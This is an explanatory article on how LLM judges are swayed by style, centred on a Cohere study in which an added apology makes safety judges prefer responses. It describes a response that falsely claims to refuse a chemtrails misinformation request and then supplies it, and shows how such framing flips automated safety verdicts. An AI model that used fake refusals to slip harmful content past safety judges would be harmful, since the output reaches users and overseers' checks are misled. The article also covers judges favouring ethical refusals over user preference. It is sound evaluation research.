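# How apologies and writing style distort preference judgments by language models

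## How a language model judges two responses, and how style can distort the verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, labels or compares the outputs of language models. Developers use them because human raters are slow and expensive, and because many chatbot requests have no single right answer that a simple program could check. LLM judges help rank models, test whether one model gives safer responses than another, and produce preference data for training new models.

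Language model judges can change their verdicts when only the style of a response changes, and an apology in the first line or a few bold headings may be enough. This matters most when the two models being compared are close in quality, because the effect of style can then exceed the real difference in quality.

### What the judge receives and returns

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives one text that contains an instruction, a user's prompt and two responses under neutral names such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It returns A, B or a tie.

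The instruction given to the judge sets the criterion for comparing the two responses. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge had to write a short explanation, then give its verdict in a fixed format that a program could read. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, used a narrower instruction, which gave the judges two worked examples and asked them to say which of two outputs was safer, without explaining their choice.

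A judge can also give a single response a score, for example from 1 to 10. Scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences between responses and may shift if the judge model changes.

### From verdicts to a win rate

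One verdict is weak evidence about a model, so evaluators collect verdicts over many prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a response or model wins. Suppose models X and Y answer the same 200 prompts, and the judge picks X 90 times, picks Y 60 times and declares 50 ties. X's win rate is then 45% and Y's is 30%. Subtracting X's losses from its wins gives a net win rate of +15%. If the evaluator drops the ties, X's win rate rises to 60%.

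Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the response shown first or the one shown second, can also affect the count. Zheng and colleagues measured it by generating two similar answers to each question and presenting them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, although they were instructed to disregard order. In one example, about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 judged whichever answer came first to be more detailed.

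For this reason, evaluators commonly judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same response won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant averaged the results of the two orders, which cancels a consistent bias towards one position without recording a tie whenever the two verdicts differ.

Newer judges may need this less. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found a position bias of at most 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. But that test used two identical responses, which is an easy case. Judges from 2023 also declared ties on identical responses, but changed their verdicts on similar ones.

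### History

LLM judging spread quickly in 2023. LMSYS, the research group behind the voting website Chatbot Arena, first explored grading by GPT-4 in the blog post that introduced its chatbot Vicuna (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). Zheng and colleagues then studied the method systematically. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases where neither declared a tie, while human experts agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The researchers also described verbosity bias, a preference for longer responses, and self-enhancement bias, a preference for the judge's own outputs, though their data could not confirm the latter. To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list with no new information. The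 padding misled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%.

### Artifacts, confounds and agreement with people

An artifact is a surface feature of a response that is irrelevant to the quality being judged but may sway the judge. A confound is a feature that varies with the quality being measured, so an observer can mistake its effect for that quality.

Language models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies and safety tend to occur together. But a model can also apologise and then comply, and the apology doesn't make that response any safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant constructed such a response to a request for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. It opens with an apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot respond, and then supplies the tweets.

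Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. This check can fail. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe responses in a dataset include an apology, a judge may agree closely with the labels only because it has learned to associate apologies with safety. The following invented counts for 200 responses illustrate the problem.

| Human label | Opens with an apology | No apology | Total |
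|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose one judge labels a response safe if it opens with an apology and unsafe otherwise. It agrees with the human label on 170 of 200 responses (80 safe and 90 unsafe), or 85%. A second judge reads the content and makes random errors on 15% of the responses, so it also agrees with the human label 85% of the time.

The difference between the judges shows in the 30 responses that either apologize but are unsafe or are safe but don't apologize. The apology detector gets all 30 wrong, while the judge that reads the content gets about 25 of them right. The overall agreement rate combines these cases with the other 170. If a new dataset has apologies in half of the safe responses and half of the unsafe ones, the apology detector's agreement rate falls to 50%, while the other judge's stays at 85%.

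Real datasets have a milder form of this problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and hedging words. Given both responses, the predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing, and between 54.7% and 62.4% of the labels on three other public test sets. Chen and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how far human agreement exceeds the best surface-only predictor, since only results within that margin can show that a judge relies on more than surface features.

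The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) also questions the human labels. It examines four assumptions about LLM judges: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and save money. Its argument relies on a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which means that repeated measurements give stable results, and validity, which means that they measure the intended concept. Agreement with people supports a judge's validity only if the human labels are valid, and practices for collecting those labels vary widely. For SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries, the original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies that used LLM judges on SummEval changed or omitted the definition of fluency, and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. The paper also cites the effect of apologies as a sign that safety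 judges rely on loose proxies for safety.

The paper draws on earlier work and reports no new experiment. Results from 2026 suggest that its concern applies to some tasks more than others. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), on European Court of Human Rights cases, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were consistent as judges, but their scores correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports much better results, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 to 0.84 between judges and people, within the range of agreement among the five human experts.

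### When a feature is irrelevant

Some stylistic features help the reader, and a judge of helpfulness may reasonably reward them. For example, numbered steps make instructions for changing a tyre easier to follow.

Other features are only correlated with quality in the data. Thorough responses tend to be long because they cover more, but padding a poor response does not make it thorough. A judge that rewards length will often pick the better response for a bad reason, and will make mistakes when the worse response is longer.

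Other features have no bearing on quality at all, such as a text's file name when the judge is assessing the writing.

Whether a feature should affect a judgment depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues give the example of register, or how formal a text is, which should affect a judgment of tone but not a judgment of whether a claim fits its evidence. Likewise, an apology before harmful instructions is irrelevant to their safety but may be relevant to politeness. Researchers studying artifacts therefore have to state the criterion before they can call a change in the verdict an error.

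### Editing one feature and judging again

The most direct way to test whether a feature affects the verdict is to use a counterfactual pair, two versions of one response that differ only in that feature. If the verdict changes by more than the normal variation between runs, the edit caused the change. In a copy test, the judge compares a response with its edited copy, and the right answer is a tie. In a win-rate test, researchers edit all of one model's responses and measure how its win rate against another model changes. The copy test isolates the feature, while the win-rate test is closer to ordinary use. The next section covers a copy test that found a preference of up to 98% for apologetic copies.

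Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, applied the editing design to single scores. Three recent models rated the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10, each under six filenames. Popov repeated every combination 152 times, for 10,944 scores in total. Filenames that named an AI model lowered the average score by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 points with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 points with Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with a neutral filename or one with the name Sergey. Differences within a single document reached 0.85 points, and their direction varied between documents, so a small average can hide larger effects on individual texts. However, the filenames were part of the prompt, and a small follow-up with uploaded files gave different results.

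The design depends on an edit that changes only the style. Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, but their generator added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In 31 of 46 cases, most annotators found that the padding had altered the original claim. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 5 of 46. The size of an effect can also depend on the text around the edit. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured the preference for an answer that begins with a bullet in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type, and found that the preference depended on the answer's length.

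A judge can also pass these tests by being insensitive to everything, for example by always declaring a tie. Chen and colleagues therefore tested seven judges on harmless edits and on edits that made a scientific claim go further than its evidence. They compared the judges at settings where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

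### Regressing verdicts on style features

Researchers can also use existing verdicts. They count features such as length, headings and lists in each response, then fit a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raises the chance of winning when the competing models are otherwise equal. They usually use a Bradley–Terry model, which a later section explains.

Regression can use many real responses without artificial edits, but on its own it establishes only an association. A positive coefficient for length may mean that the judge favors padding, that readers benefit from more detail, or that longer responses are better in ways nobody measured. For example, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether people voting in MT-Bench really preferred length or whether some other flaw in the dataset made the votes predictable from surface form.

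### Comparing the judge with people

A judge may like a feature that people also like. To find out whether it goes too far, researchers can show the same pairs to human readers and compare the two preferences. Soumik expresses the preference of a judge as a signed bias score:

b = P(judge picks the version with the feature) − P(judge picks the version without it)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and ties count in the total. Suppose a judge compares 50 pairs, each with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and evaluates each pair in both orders. Of the 100 verdicts, 68 favour markdown, 12 favour plain prose and 20 are ties, so the score is 0.68 − 0.12 = 0.56. If people choose markdown in 44 of 100 verdicts, plain prose in 32 and a tie in 24, their score is 0.12, which is 0.44 lower than the judge's. A score of zero can mean that every verdict was a tie or that the judge picked each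 version equally often.

Soumik compared five model judges with two human annotators on 30 pairs. The annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of cases, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. With only 30 pairs, the standard error of a rate near 57% is about nine percentage points, so the gap is convincing for the judge at 97% but much less so for the one at 73%. The comparison also uses human preference as the standard, and people may themselves reward formatting that adds nothing to the content.

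## The apology experiment with eleven safety judges

The preference of up to 98% for apologetic copies comes from a study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant at Cohere, a company that develops language models. They posted the first version in March 2025 and published the study that July at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. They tested whether LLM judges still pick the same response as safer after one of the two responses gains text unrelated to safety. They also measured how well the judges agree with people, how often a judge contradicts itself on a second run, and whether a panel of judges is harder to mislead than a single judge.

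### The responses, the labels and the judges

Safety annotation specialists wrote 576 prompts, and five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, generated the responses. Removing failed outputs left 4,606 responses in 2,303 pairs. Half of the pairs (1,152) concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Another 484 concern sexually explicit content, 428 toxicity, 131 misinformation and 108 self-harm. An average over the whole dataset therefore depends mostly on the two categories of sexual content and very little on misinformation or self-harm.

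Three trained annotators labelled each pair in four of the categories, and the majority decided which response was safer. For CSAM, two specialists from ActiveFence, an online safety company, labelled each pair. They agreed 97% of the time, and the more senior specialist settled the rest. These details are from the appendix and contradict the main text, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant write that every pair had three labels.

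The judges and the human annotators also followed different rules for ties. The judges had to answer "Tie" whenever two responses were equally safe. The annotators could choose a tie if the responses were very similar, but the researchers encouraged them to pick the higher-quality response when both were equally safe. Some disagreements between the judges and the annotators may therefore come from this difference in instructions.

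The eleven judges belong to five model families, with at least one larger and one smaller model from each. The oldest is a preview of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 and the newest is GPT-4o mini from July 2024. All ran at temperature zero, where a model should always return its most probable answer.

Both worked examples in the judges' prompt use the same question, which assumes that global elites need to control populations. In one example, the response that condemns the idea is the safer of the two. In the other, both responses make nearly the same points, but one is wordier, and the correct answer is a tie. The prompt therefore included an example in which wordiness does not affect safety, but no such example for apologies.

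### The five artifacts

For the apology artifact, the researchers added the same sentence to the start of every response and left the rest unchanged. The sentence, which opens the chemtrails example, is an apology stating that the chatbot cannot respond.

The authority artifact adds an opening phrase that credits Wikipedia and academic research, and an invented source at the end. The researchers expected judges to favour this artifact because safe responses about misinformation often cite sources. The halo artifact adds a closing sentence that offers more help. Refusals often end this way. The artifact is named after the halo effect in psychology, in which a good impression of one trait carries over to unrelated traits.

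To test the effect of verbosity, the researchers had Cohere's Command R model rewrite each response at greater length, with instructions to keep the meaning and add no new information. To test the effect of position, they only swapped the order of the two responses.

The fixed sentences make it easy to see what changed. But each artifact has only one wording, so the experiment cannot show whether a shorter apology, or one without the refusal, would have the same effect.

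Two of the artifacts, verbosity and invented sources, may also change how safe a response is. In the published example of verbosity, the rewrite turned "clear" evidence for chemtrails into "irrefutable" evidence, which is a stronger false claim. The researchers read the rewrites to check them but don't report how many changed the meaning. An invented source can make a conspiracy theory more convincing, so a judge might have good reason to consider that version less safe.

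### How the two tests count verdicts

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant call their copy test "tie detection". The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the score is the edited copy's net win rate. For example, a judge that compares 1,000 responses with their apologetic copies gives 2,000 verdicts. If it picks the apologetic copy 1,500 times, picks the original 100 times and declares a tie 400 times, its score is (1,500 − 100) / 2,000, or +70%.

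The same score could come from 1,400 picks for the apologetic copy and 600 ties. Scores near 100 leave less room for such differences. A judge with a score of +97 must have picked the apologetic copy in between 97% and 98.5% of its verdicts.

The score measures how consistently a judge prefers a feature, not how strongly. A judge that finds every apologetic copy only slightly safer, and never declares a tie, would score +100.

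The second test measures the win-rate shift. Suppose models A and B answer 200 prompts, and the judge picks A 80 times and B 70 times, with 50 ties. A's win rate is 40% and B's is 35%. The researchers add the apology to all of A's responses and judge the pairs again. If A now wins 104 times, its win rate rises by 12 points to 52%. They then restore A's original responses and add the apology to B's instead. If B's win rate rises by 8 points to 43%, the average shift is +10 points.

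The researchers count any shift above 2 points as meaningful.

### Apologies and the 98% figure

The table gives Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results for apology and position, along with each judge's agreement with people and the share of its verdicts that changed on a repeat run. Positive scores mean the judge favours the apology or, for position, the response shown first.

| Judge | Apology: tie detection | Apology: win-rate shift | Position: tie detection | Position: win-rate shift | Agreement with people | Verdicts changed on repeat |
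|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | +5 | −4 | 67% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 0 | −15 | 68% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | +1 | −23 | 69% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −11 | −29 | 66% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +9 | +18 | 71% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +64 | +4 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −1 | −16 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | +1 | −1 | 65% | 0.0% |
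| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | 0 | −12 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | +13 | 62% | 0.7% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 | 62% | 1.6% |

Nine of the eleven judges clearly preferred the apologetic copy. Command R Plus showed almost no preference, and Command R preferred the original. These two models, both made by Cohere, also had the lowest agreement with people.

The abstract by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant puts the largest effect of the apology at "up to 98%", though the highest score in their table is 97. This figure is a net preference between two nearly identical texts, where only the apology could decide the verdict, not the number of points a model would gain on a leaderboard by apologizing. With the same judge, GPT-4 Turbo, the apology moved a model's win rate by 15 points, the largest such shift in the study.

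*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in GPT models, cites the figure without its context, saying that apologetic language can "flip safety preferences by up to 98%". In tie detection, the two responses don't differ in safety, so the judge has no earlier preference to flip.

The gap between 97 and 15 is plausible because the two responses in the win-rate test come from different models and often differ in content. If a judge sees a clear difference in safety in 85 of 100 pairs, even a complete preference for apologies can change its verdict only in the other 15. Some responses were probably refusals that already contained an apology, and a second one would add little. The published scores combine refusals with harmful responses, so they do not show how much each contributed.

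### Position and the other artifacts

A response's position affected the win rate more than the apology did for seven of the eleven judges. The largest position shift was 29 points, for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second response. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's text gives the range as 4% to 30%, but their table has Command R at 0 and Mixtral 8x7B at 1.

A test on identical texts is a poor guide to a judge's position bias in practice. Several judges that handled position well in tie detection did badly on real pairs. GPT-4o, for example, had no position bias when the two texts were identical, but a bias of 15 points when they came from different models. By contrast, Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first of two identical responses but had a shift of only 4 points on real pairs.

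Position bias is easier to correct, however, because averaging over both response orders largely cancels it. The effect of an apology remains after averaging because the apology stays with the same response in either order.

Verbosity had little effect on win rates, at most 2 points for any judge. In tie detection, most judges were neutral or preferred the shorter version, with GPT-4 Turbo at −25 and Mixtral 8x7B at −22. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant see this as evidence against the common belief that LLM judges prefer long responses. They argue that earlier experiments may have changed the quality of responses along with their length. Their own prompt may also have contributed, since it includes an example in which a wordier response deserves a tie. The result also comes from judgments of safety, where extra detail is less obviously useful than in judgments of helpfulness.

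The halo artifact, an offer of help, moved win rates by no more than 2 points. In tie detection, Claude 3 Sonnet scored −17 and GPT-4 Turbo −14, so both judged a response slightly worse when it included the offer, while Claude 3 Haiku scored +10.

The authority artifact also made most judges less likely to favor a response. Command R scored −48 in tie detection, and the largest drop in win rate was 8 points. The researchers had expected the opposite effect and did not determine the cause.

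A later experiment found a strong preference for citations, as expected. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source titles and similar signs of evidence. On questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several texts, GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Length alone did not explain the effect. The newer judges may differ from the older ones, but the task also differs. Citing a source usually improves an answer to a factual question, whereas the Cohere study attached a fake source to responses that were often harmful.

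### Two equally safe models with different habits

Real models do not add an apology to every response, so the win-rate shift in an ordinary comparison would be smaller than the largest one reported. The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of that smaller shift.

Suppose models X and Y refuse the same requests and answer the others equally safely. X apologises in 70% of its responses and Y in only 30%, because Y usually declines without apologising. If the judge ignored apologies, each model would win 40% of the comparisons and the rest would be ties.

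Assume that an apology matters only when one of the two responses contains it, and that it is worth the same to either model. Let s be the shift when all of one model's responses gain an apology. The expected shift in X's favour is then

shift = s × (X's apology rate − Y's apology rate)

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, s is 15 points, so the shift is 15 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 6 points. X would win 46% of the comparisons instead of 40% and appear to be the safer model. With Command R, s is −8 and X's win rate would fall by about 3 points, so the choice of judge alone could change which model seems safer.

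More prompts would not solve this problem. With 500 prompts, a 40% win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 6-point shift could easily be mistaken for a real difference. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points but the shift would still be 6 points, so the false result would look more certain.

The estimate depends on the effect growing in proportion to the difference in apology rates, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not test. It also depends on a natural apology having the same effect as the sentence they inserted. The true effect could be larger, because their responses already included some apologies before the edit, or smaller, because an ordinary apology may be less explicit than a statement that the chatbot cannot respond.

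### Model size, human agreement and repeated runs

Developers often choose the largest available model as a judge. In the win-rate test, larger models were less sensitive to apologies in four of the five families. The apology moved the verdicts of Llama 3 8B by 12 points and those of Llama 3 70B by 6. The exception was the GPT-4 family, where GPT-4o mini was slightly less sensitive than the two larger models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may strengthen their bias toward certain phrases, but they did not test this explanation.

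Tie detection showed no clear pattern by model size. On real pairs, the smaller model showed less position bias than the larger one in the Llama, Command and Mistral families, and more in the Claude and GPT-4 families.

Overall agreement with people ranged from 62% to 71%. It was 66% to 78% for CSAM, but only 47% to 59% for self-harm. Because half of the pairs concern CSAM, the overall figures are higher than they would be in a balanced dataset. Llama 3 70B's overall agreement was 71%, but its average across the five categories was 65%.

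Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant write in their main text that smaller judges always agreed with people less than larger ones did, but they acknowledge exceptions in the appendix. Their table shows that Command R and Command R Plus both had 62% agreement, and that GPT-4o mini, at 69%, had higher agreement than both larger GPT-4 models. They also write that every judge agreed with people most on CSAM, but Mistral Large had 69% agreement on CSAM and 73% on sexually explicit content.

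Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement with people but still preferred the apologetic copy by 66 points. Across the eleven judges, the correlation between agreement and the size of the apology preference is about 0.5, so the judges that agreed more with people tended to be more sensitive to apologies. This is weak evidence, because the correlation falls to about 0.2 without Command R Plus.

Command R Plus's results are difficult to interpret. The apology barely affected its judgments, but this may be because it declared too many ties, which would also explain its low agreement with people who had preferred one response. The published tables do not show how often each judge declared a tie on real pairs.

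Zhao and colleagues found this kind of failure when they gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. The strictest version eliminated the preference for citations, but it also made GPT-5.5 declare a tie on nearly all pairs in which one answer had a gap in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 picked the better answer in only 2% of these cases, although two human annotators had both preferred it in 91 of the 100 pairs.

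In the Cohere study's final check, GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs again and changed 5.7% of its verdicts, even at temperature zero. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping can slightly alter the order of the calculations. This produces tiny numerical differences, which can change a verdict when the judge is almost equally likely to choose either answer.

Most of these changes cancelled out. No judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points between runs, so random variation cannot explain shifts of 10 to 15 points due to apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant still recommend repeating the runs and averaging the results, because models on a leaderboard may be less than a point apart.

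### Juries

A jury is a panel of judges that decides by majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested a jury of the larger models from each family, a jury of the smaller models, and a "Strong" jury of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose Command R Plus because it resisted most artifacts, and the other two because they agreed well with people and had opposite position biases.

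The Strong jury was the least sensitive of the three juries to artifacts, and the researchers report that it was much less sensitive than the individual judges. They show this in plots but don't give the numbers. Apologies and position still affected its verdicts.

The members' individual scores suggest why. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet both prefer apologetic copies, so they can outvote Command R Plus. Suppose Llama picks the apologetic copy 66% of the time and Claude 46%, and that all other votes are ties. If their choices are independent, they agree on the apologetic copy and decide the verdict in about 30% of cases. If Llama picks it every time Claude does, the figure is 46%. Both results are better than Llama's 66%, but Command R Plus alone would do better than either.

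The position biases don't balance perfectly either. Llama 3 70B favours the first response by 18 points and Command R Plus favours it by 13, while Claude 3 Sonnet favours the second by 16.

All three juries agreed with people about as often as the best single judge, Llama 3 70B, which reached 71%. The jury of larger models also reached 71% and the other two reached 70%, while the average judge reached about 67%. The Strong jury's main advantage is combining high agreement with lower sensitivity to artifacts. However, the researchers chose its members using results from the same tests they then used to evaluate it, so it might do less well on new data.

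Later work gives a more general reason for modest expectations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to make the same mistakes. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in a panel as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

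Kohli did not test stylistic artifacts, but the same reasoning applies to them. A jury can cancel out its members' biases when they run in opposite directions, but it does much less to reduce a bias they share. Nine of the eleven judges in the Cohere study shared the preference for apologies.

### Is a false refusal only a matter of style?

The main objection to the apology test is that the added sentence changes more than the tone. In it, the chatbot claims that it cannot respond, which a judge could read as content because it tells the user that the request is inappropriate. A false claim about chemtrails might also be slightly less persuasive after such an opening. On this view, a small preference for the apologetic copy would be reasonable, and tie detection would turn that preference into a very high score if the judge held it consistently.

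Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant assume that a tie is the right answer. Their human annotators labelled the original pairs, but the study reports no human judgments of the edited copies, so it does not directly check how people would judge a response that claims to refuse and then complies.

There is still a good case for calling the preference an error. The apology leaves the harmful text unchanged, and a user who wanted the ten tweets still receives them. Refusals make responses safer by withholding content, which the apology does not do. The win-rate test also shows that the apology changed some verdicts on responses with different content, so the preference was more than a tiebreaker between identical texts.

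*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this question because it separates changes of tone from text that makes a new claim. The researchers added fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public benchmark. Eight judges then labelled each reply separately as safe or unsafe, so they could not choose a copy merely for being slightly safer. A verdict counted as an error only if the added text changed it from correct to wrong.

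Adding a false refusal to the start of a reply changed 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", although under the grading instructions a refusal followed by harmful detail is still unsafe. When GPT-4o mini graded the same unedited reply several times, its verdicts differed in only 0.5% of cases. It was also a judge in the Cohere study, where it preferred apologetic copies by 76 points.

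Text that altered only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a moral reflection, changed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, compared with 6.2% for text that made a new claim. For Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect unsafe content, the figures were 1.7% and 5.3%. The individual tone effects were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

These results support part of the objection. Falsely claiming to refuse seems to influence judges much more than a regretful tone does, so "apology bias" is a somewhat misleading name. But the results also support the view that the changed verdicts are mistakes. Human annotators checked 145 items and found that the added text left the original content intact in all of them. They also reviewed 100 changed verdicts, confirmed 90 as errors, and attributed the other ten to wrong labels in the benchmark.

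The false refusal in this experiment also included a second framing device, so its effect may not come from the refusal alone. The next section covers how people react to genuine refusals.

### Newer judges

All eleven judges in the Cohere study date from 2023 or 2024. No one appears to have repeated its pairwise apology test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores of +97 and +83 may not apply to current judges.

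The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose judges included some models from 2025. The false refusal changed 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on harmful replies, but only 0.4% (a single reply) for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety classifier from OpenAI. Adding a disclaimer in front of the replies made Claude Haiku 4.5 stricter, and it correctly marked as unsafe ten harmful replies that it had previously missed.

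Some newer judges are therefore not misled by a false refusal, but others still are. The general-purpose models in this experiment were small or mid-sized, and labelling one reply is easier than comparing two. A judge might correctly call both versions of a harmful reply unsafe and still choose the apologetic one when asked which is safer.

Goldfarb-Tarrant also worked on a later study of safety judges, which did not repeat the apology test. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges used explanations of unfamiliar slang well. But when the researchers changed the definition of what counts as unsafe, the judges mostly kept to the standards they had learned in training.

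This could mean that a learned link between refusals and safety is also hard to remove with instructions. But when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only harmful content, the share of verdicts changed by the false refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The two findings are compatible because this instruction kept the usual meaning of "unsafe" and only told the judge what to disregard.

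## Apologies and refusals in other safety judgments

The Cohere study measured the apology effect on edited responses. In ordinary use, a judge evaluates models' unedited refusals, which vary in length, tone and the reasons given. Many safety benchmarks also have the judge label one response at a time as safe or unsafe, which is a simpler task than pairwise comparison.

### Real refusals in Chatbot Arena

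On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads responses from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, started with 57,477 of these comparisons and kept the 49,938 that contained only a single prompt. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs, using the prompt format that Zheng and colleagues introduced.

Pasch divided the responses into five classes. An ethical refusal declines a request because it is harmful, illegal or inappropriate. A technical refusal declines because the model lacks some ability or information, such as live news. Ethical and technical disclaimers raise the same concerns but still answer at least part of the request. All other responses count as normal. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a small language model, which classified responses with 88% accuracy.

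The table shows the percentage of wins, losses and ties for each class, with the net win rate in brackets.

| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36 / 33 / 31 (+3) | 46 / 44 / 9 (+2) | 50 / 47 / 3 (+3) |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 / 28 (+4) | 46 / 46 / 8 (0) | 49 / 49 / 2 (0) |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 / 39 / 31 (−9) | 43 / 48 / 9 (−5) | 44 / 53 / 3 (−9) |
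| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 (−43) | 31 / 50 / 19 (−19) | 27 / 58 / 15 (−31) |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 (−30) | 27 / 59 / 14 (−32) | 24 / 66 / 9 (−42) |

Ethical refusals won 8% of the time when users were the judges, 31% when GPT-4o was the judge and 27% when Llama was. Pasch calls this difference between users and models "moderation bias".

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the judges declared far fewer ties than the users did. Suppose both models refuse a request and the user declares a tie. If the judge instead picks one of the refusals, ethical refusals gain one win and one loss, which raises their win rate even though the judge has shown no preference for refusing.

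The net win rate avoids this problem because the extra win and the extra loss cancel out. By that measure, GPT-4o was 24 points more favourable to ethical refusals than users were, and Llama was 12 points more so. For technical refusals, GPT-4o was close to the users and Llama was 12 points harsher. So the judges were lenient only towards refusals that gave a moral or legal reason.

Refusals also tend to be short, which could affect the verdicts. Pasch therefore ran regressions that controlled for the length of both competing responses and their similarity to the prompt. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. Users therefore penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both models penalised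 technical refusals more.

Pasch did not record which refusals contained an apology, so the study can't isolate the effect of apologising. But the paper's examples of both ethical and technical refusals begin with "I'm sorry", and the judges favoured only the ethical ones. If both kinds contain apologies about equally often, a preference for apologies would have helped both, so the stated reason for refusing probably matters more here than the apology.

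### A judge's error or a different standard?

Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right. Chatbot Arena users vote on responses to their own requests, and they usually wanted an answer. Someone who asks for help with a fraud may vote against a refusal that protects the victim. Pasch adds that refusals can protect children and other vulnerable users, and that some platforms have a legal duty to moderate content. Users' votes are therefore a poor standard for safety, though a reasonable one for satisfaction.

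The criteria in the instruction by Zheng and colleagues do not include safety, so a judge that follows them should give a refusal little credit for caution. Pasch suggests that the judges reward ethical refusals because their developers trained them to value safe behaviour, but the study did not examine their training, so it cannot confirm this.

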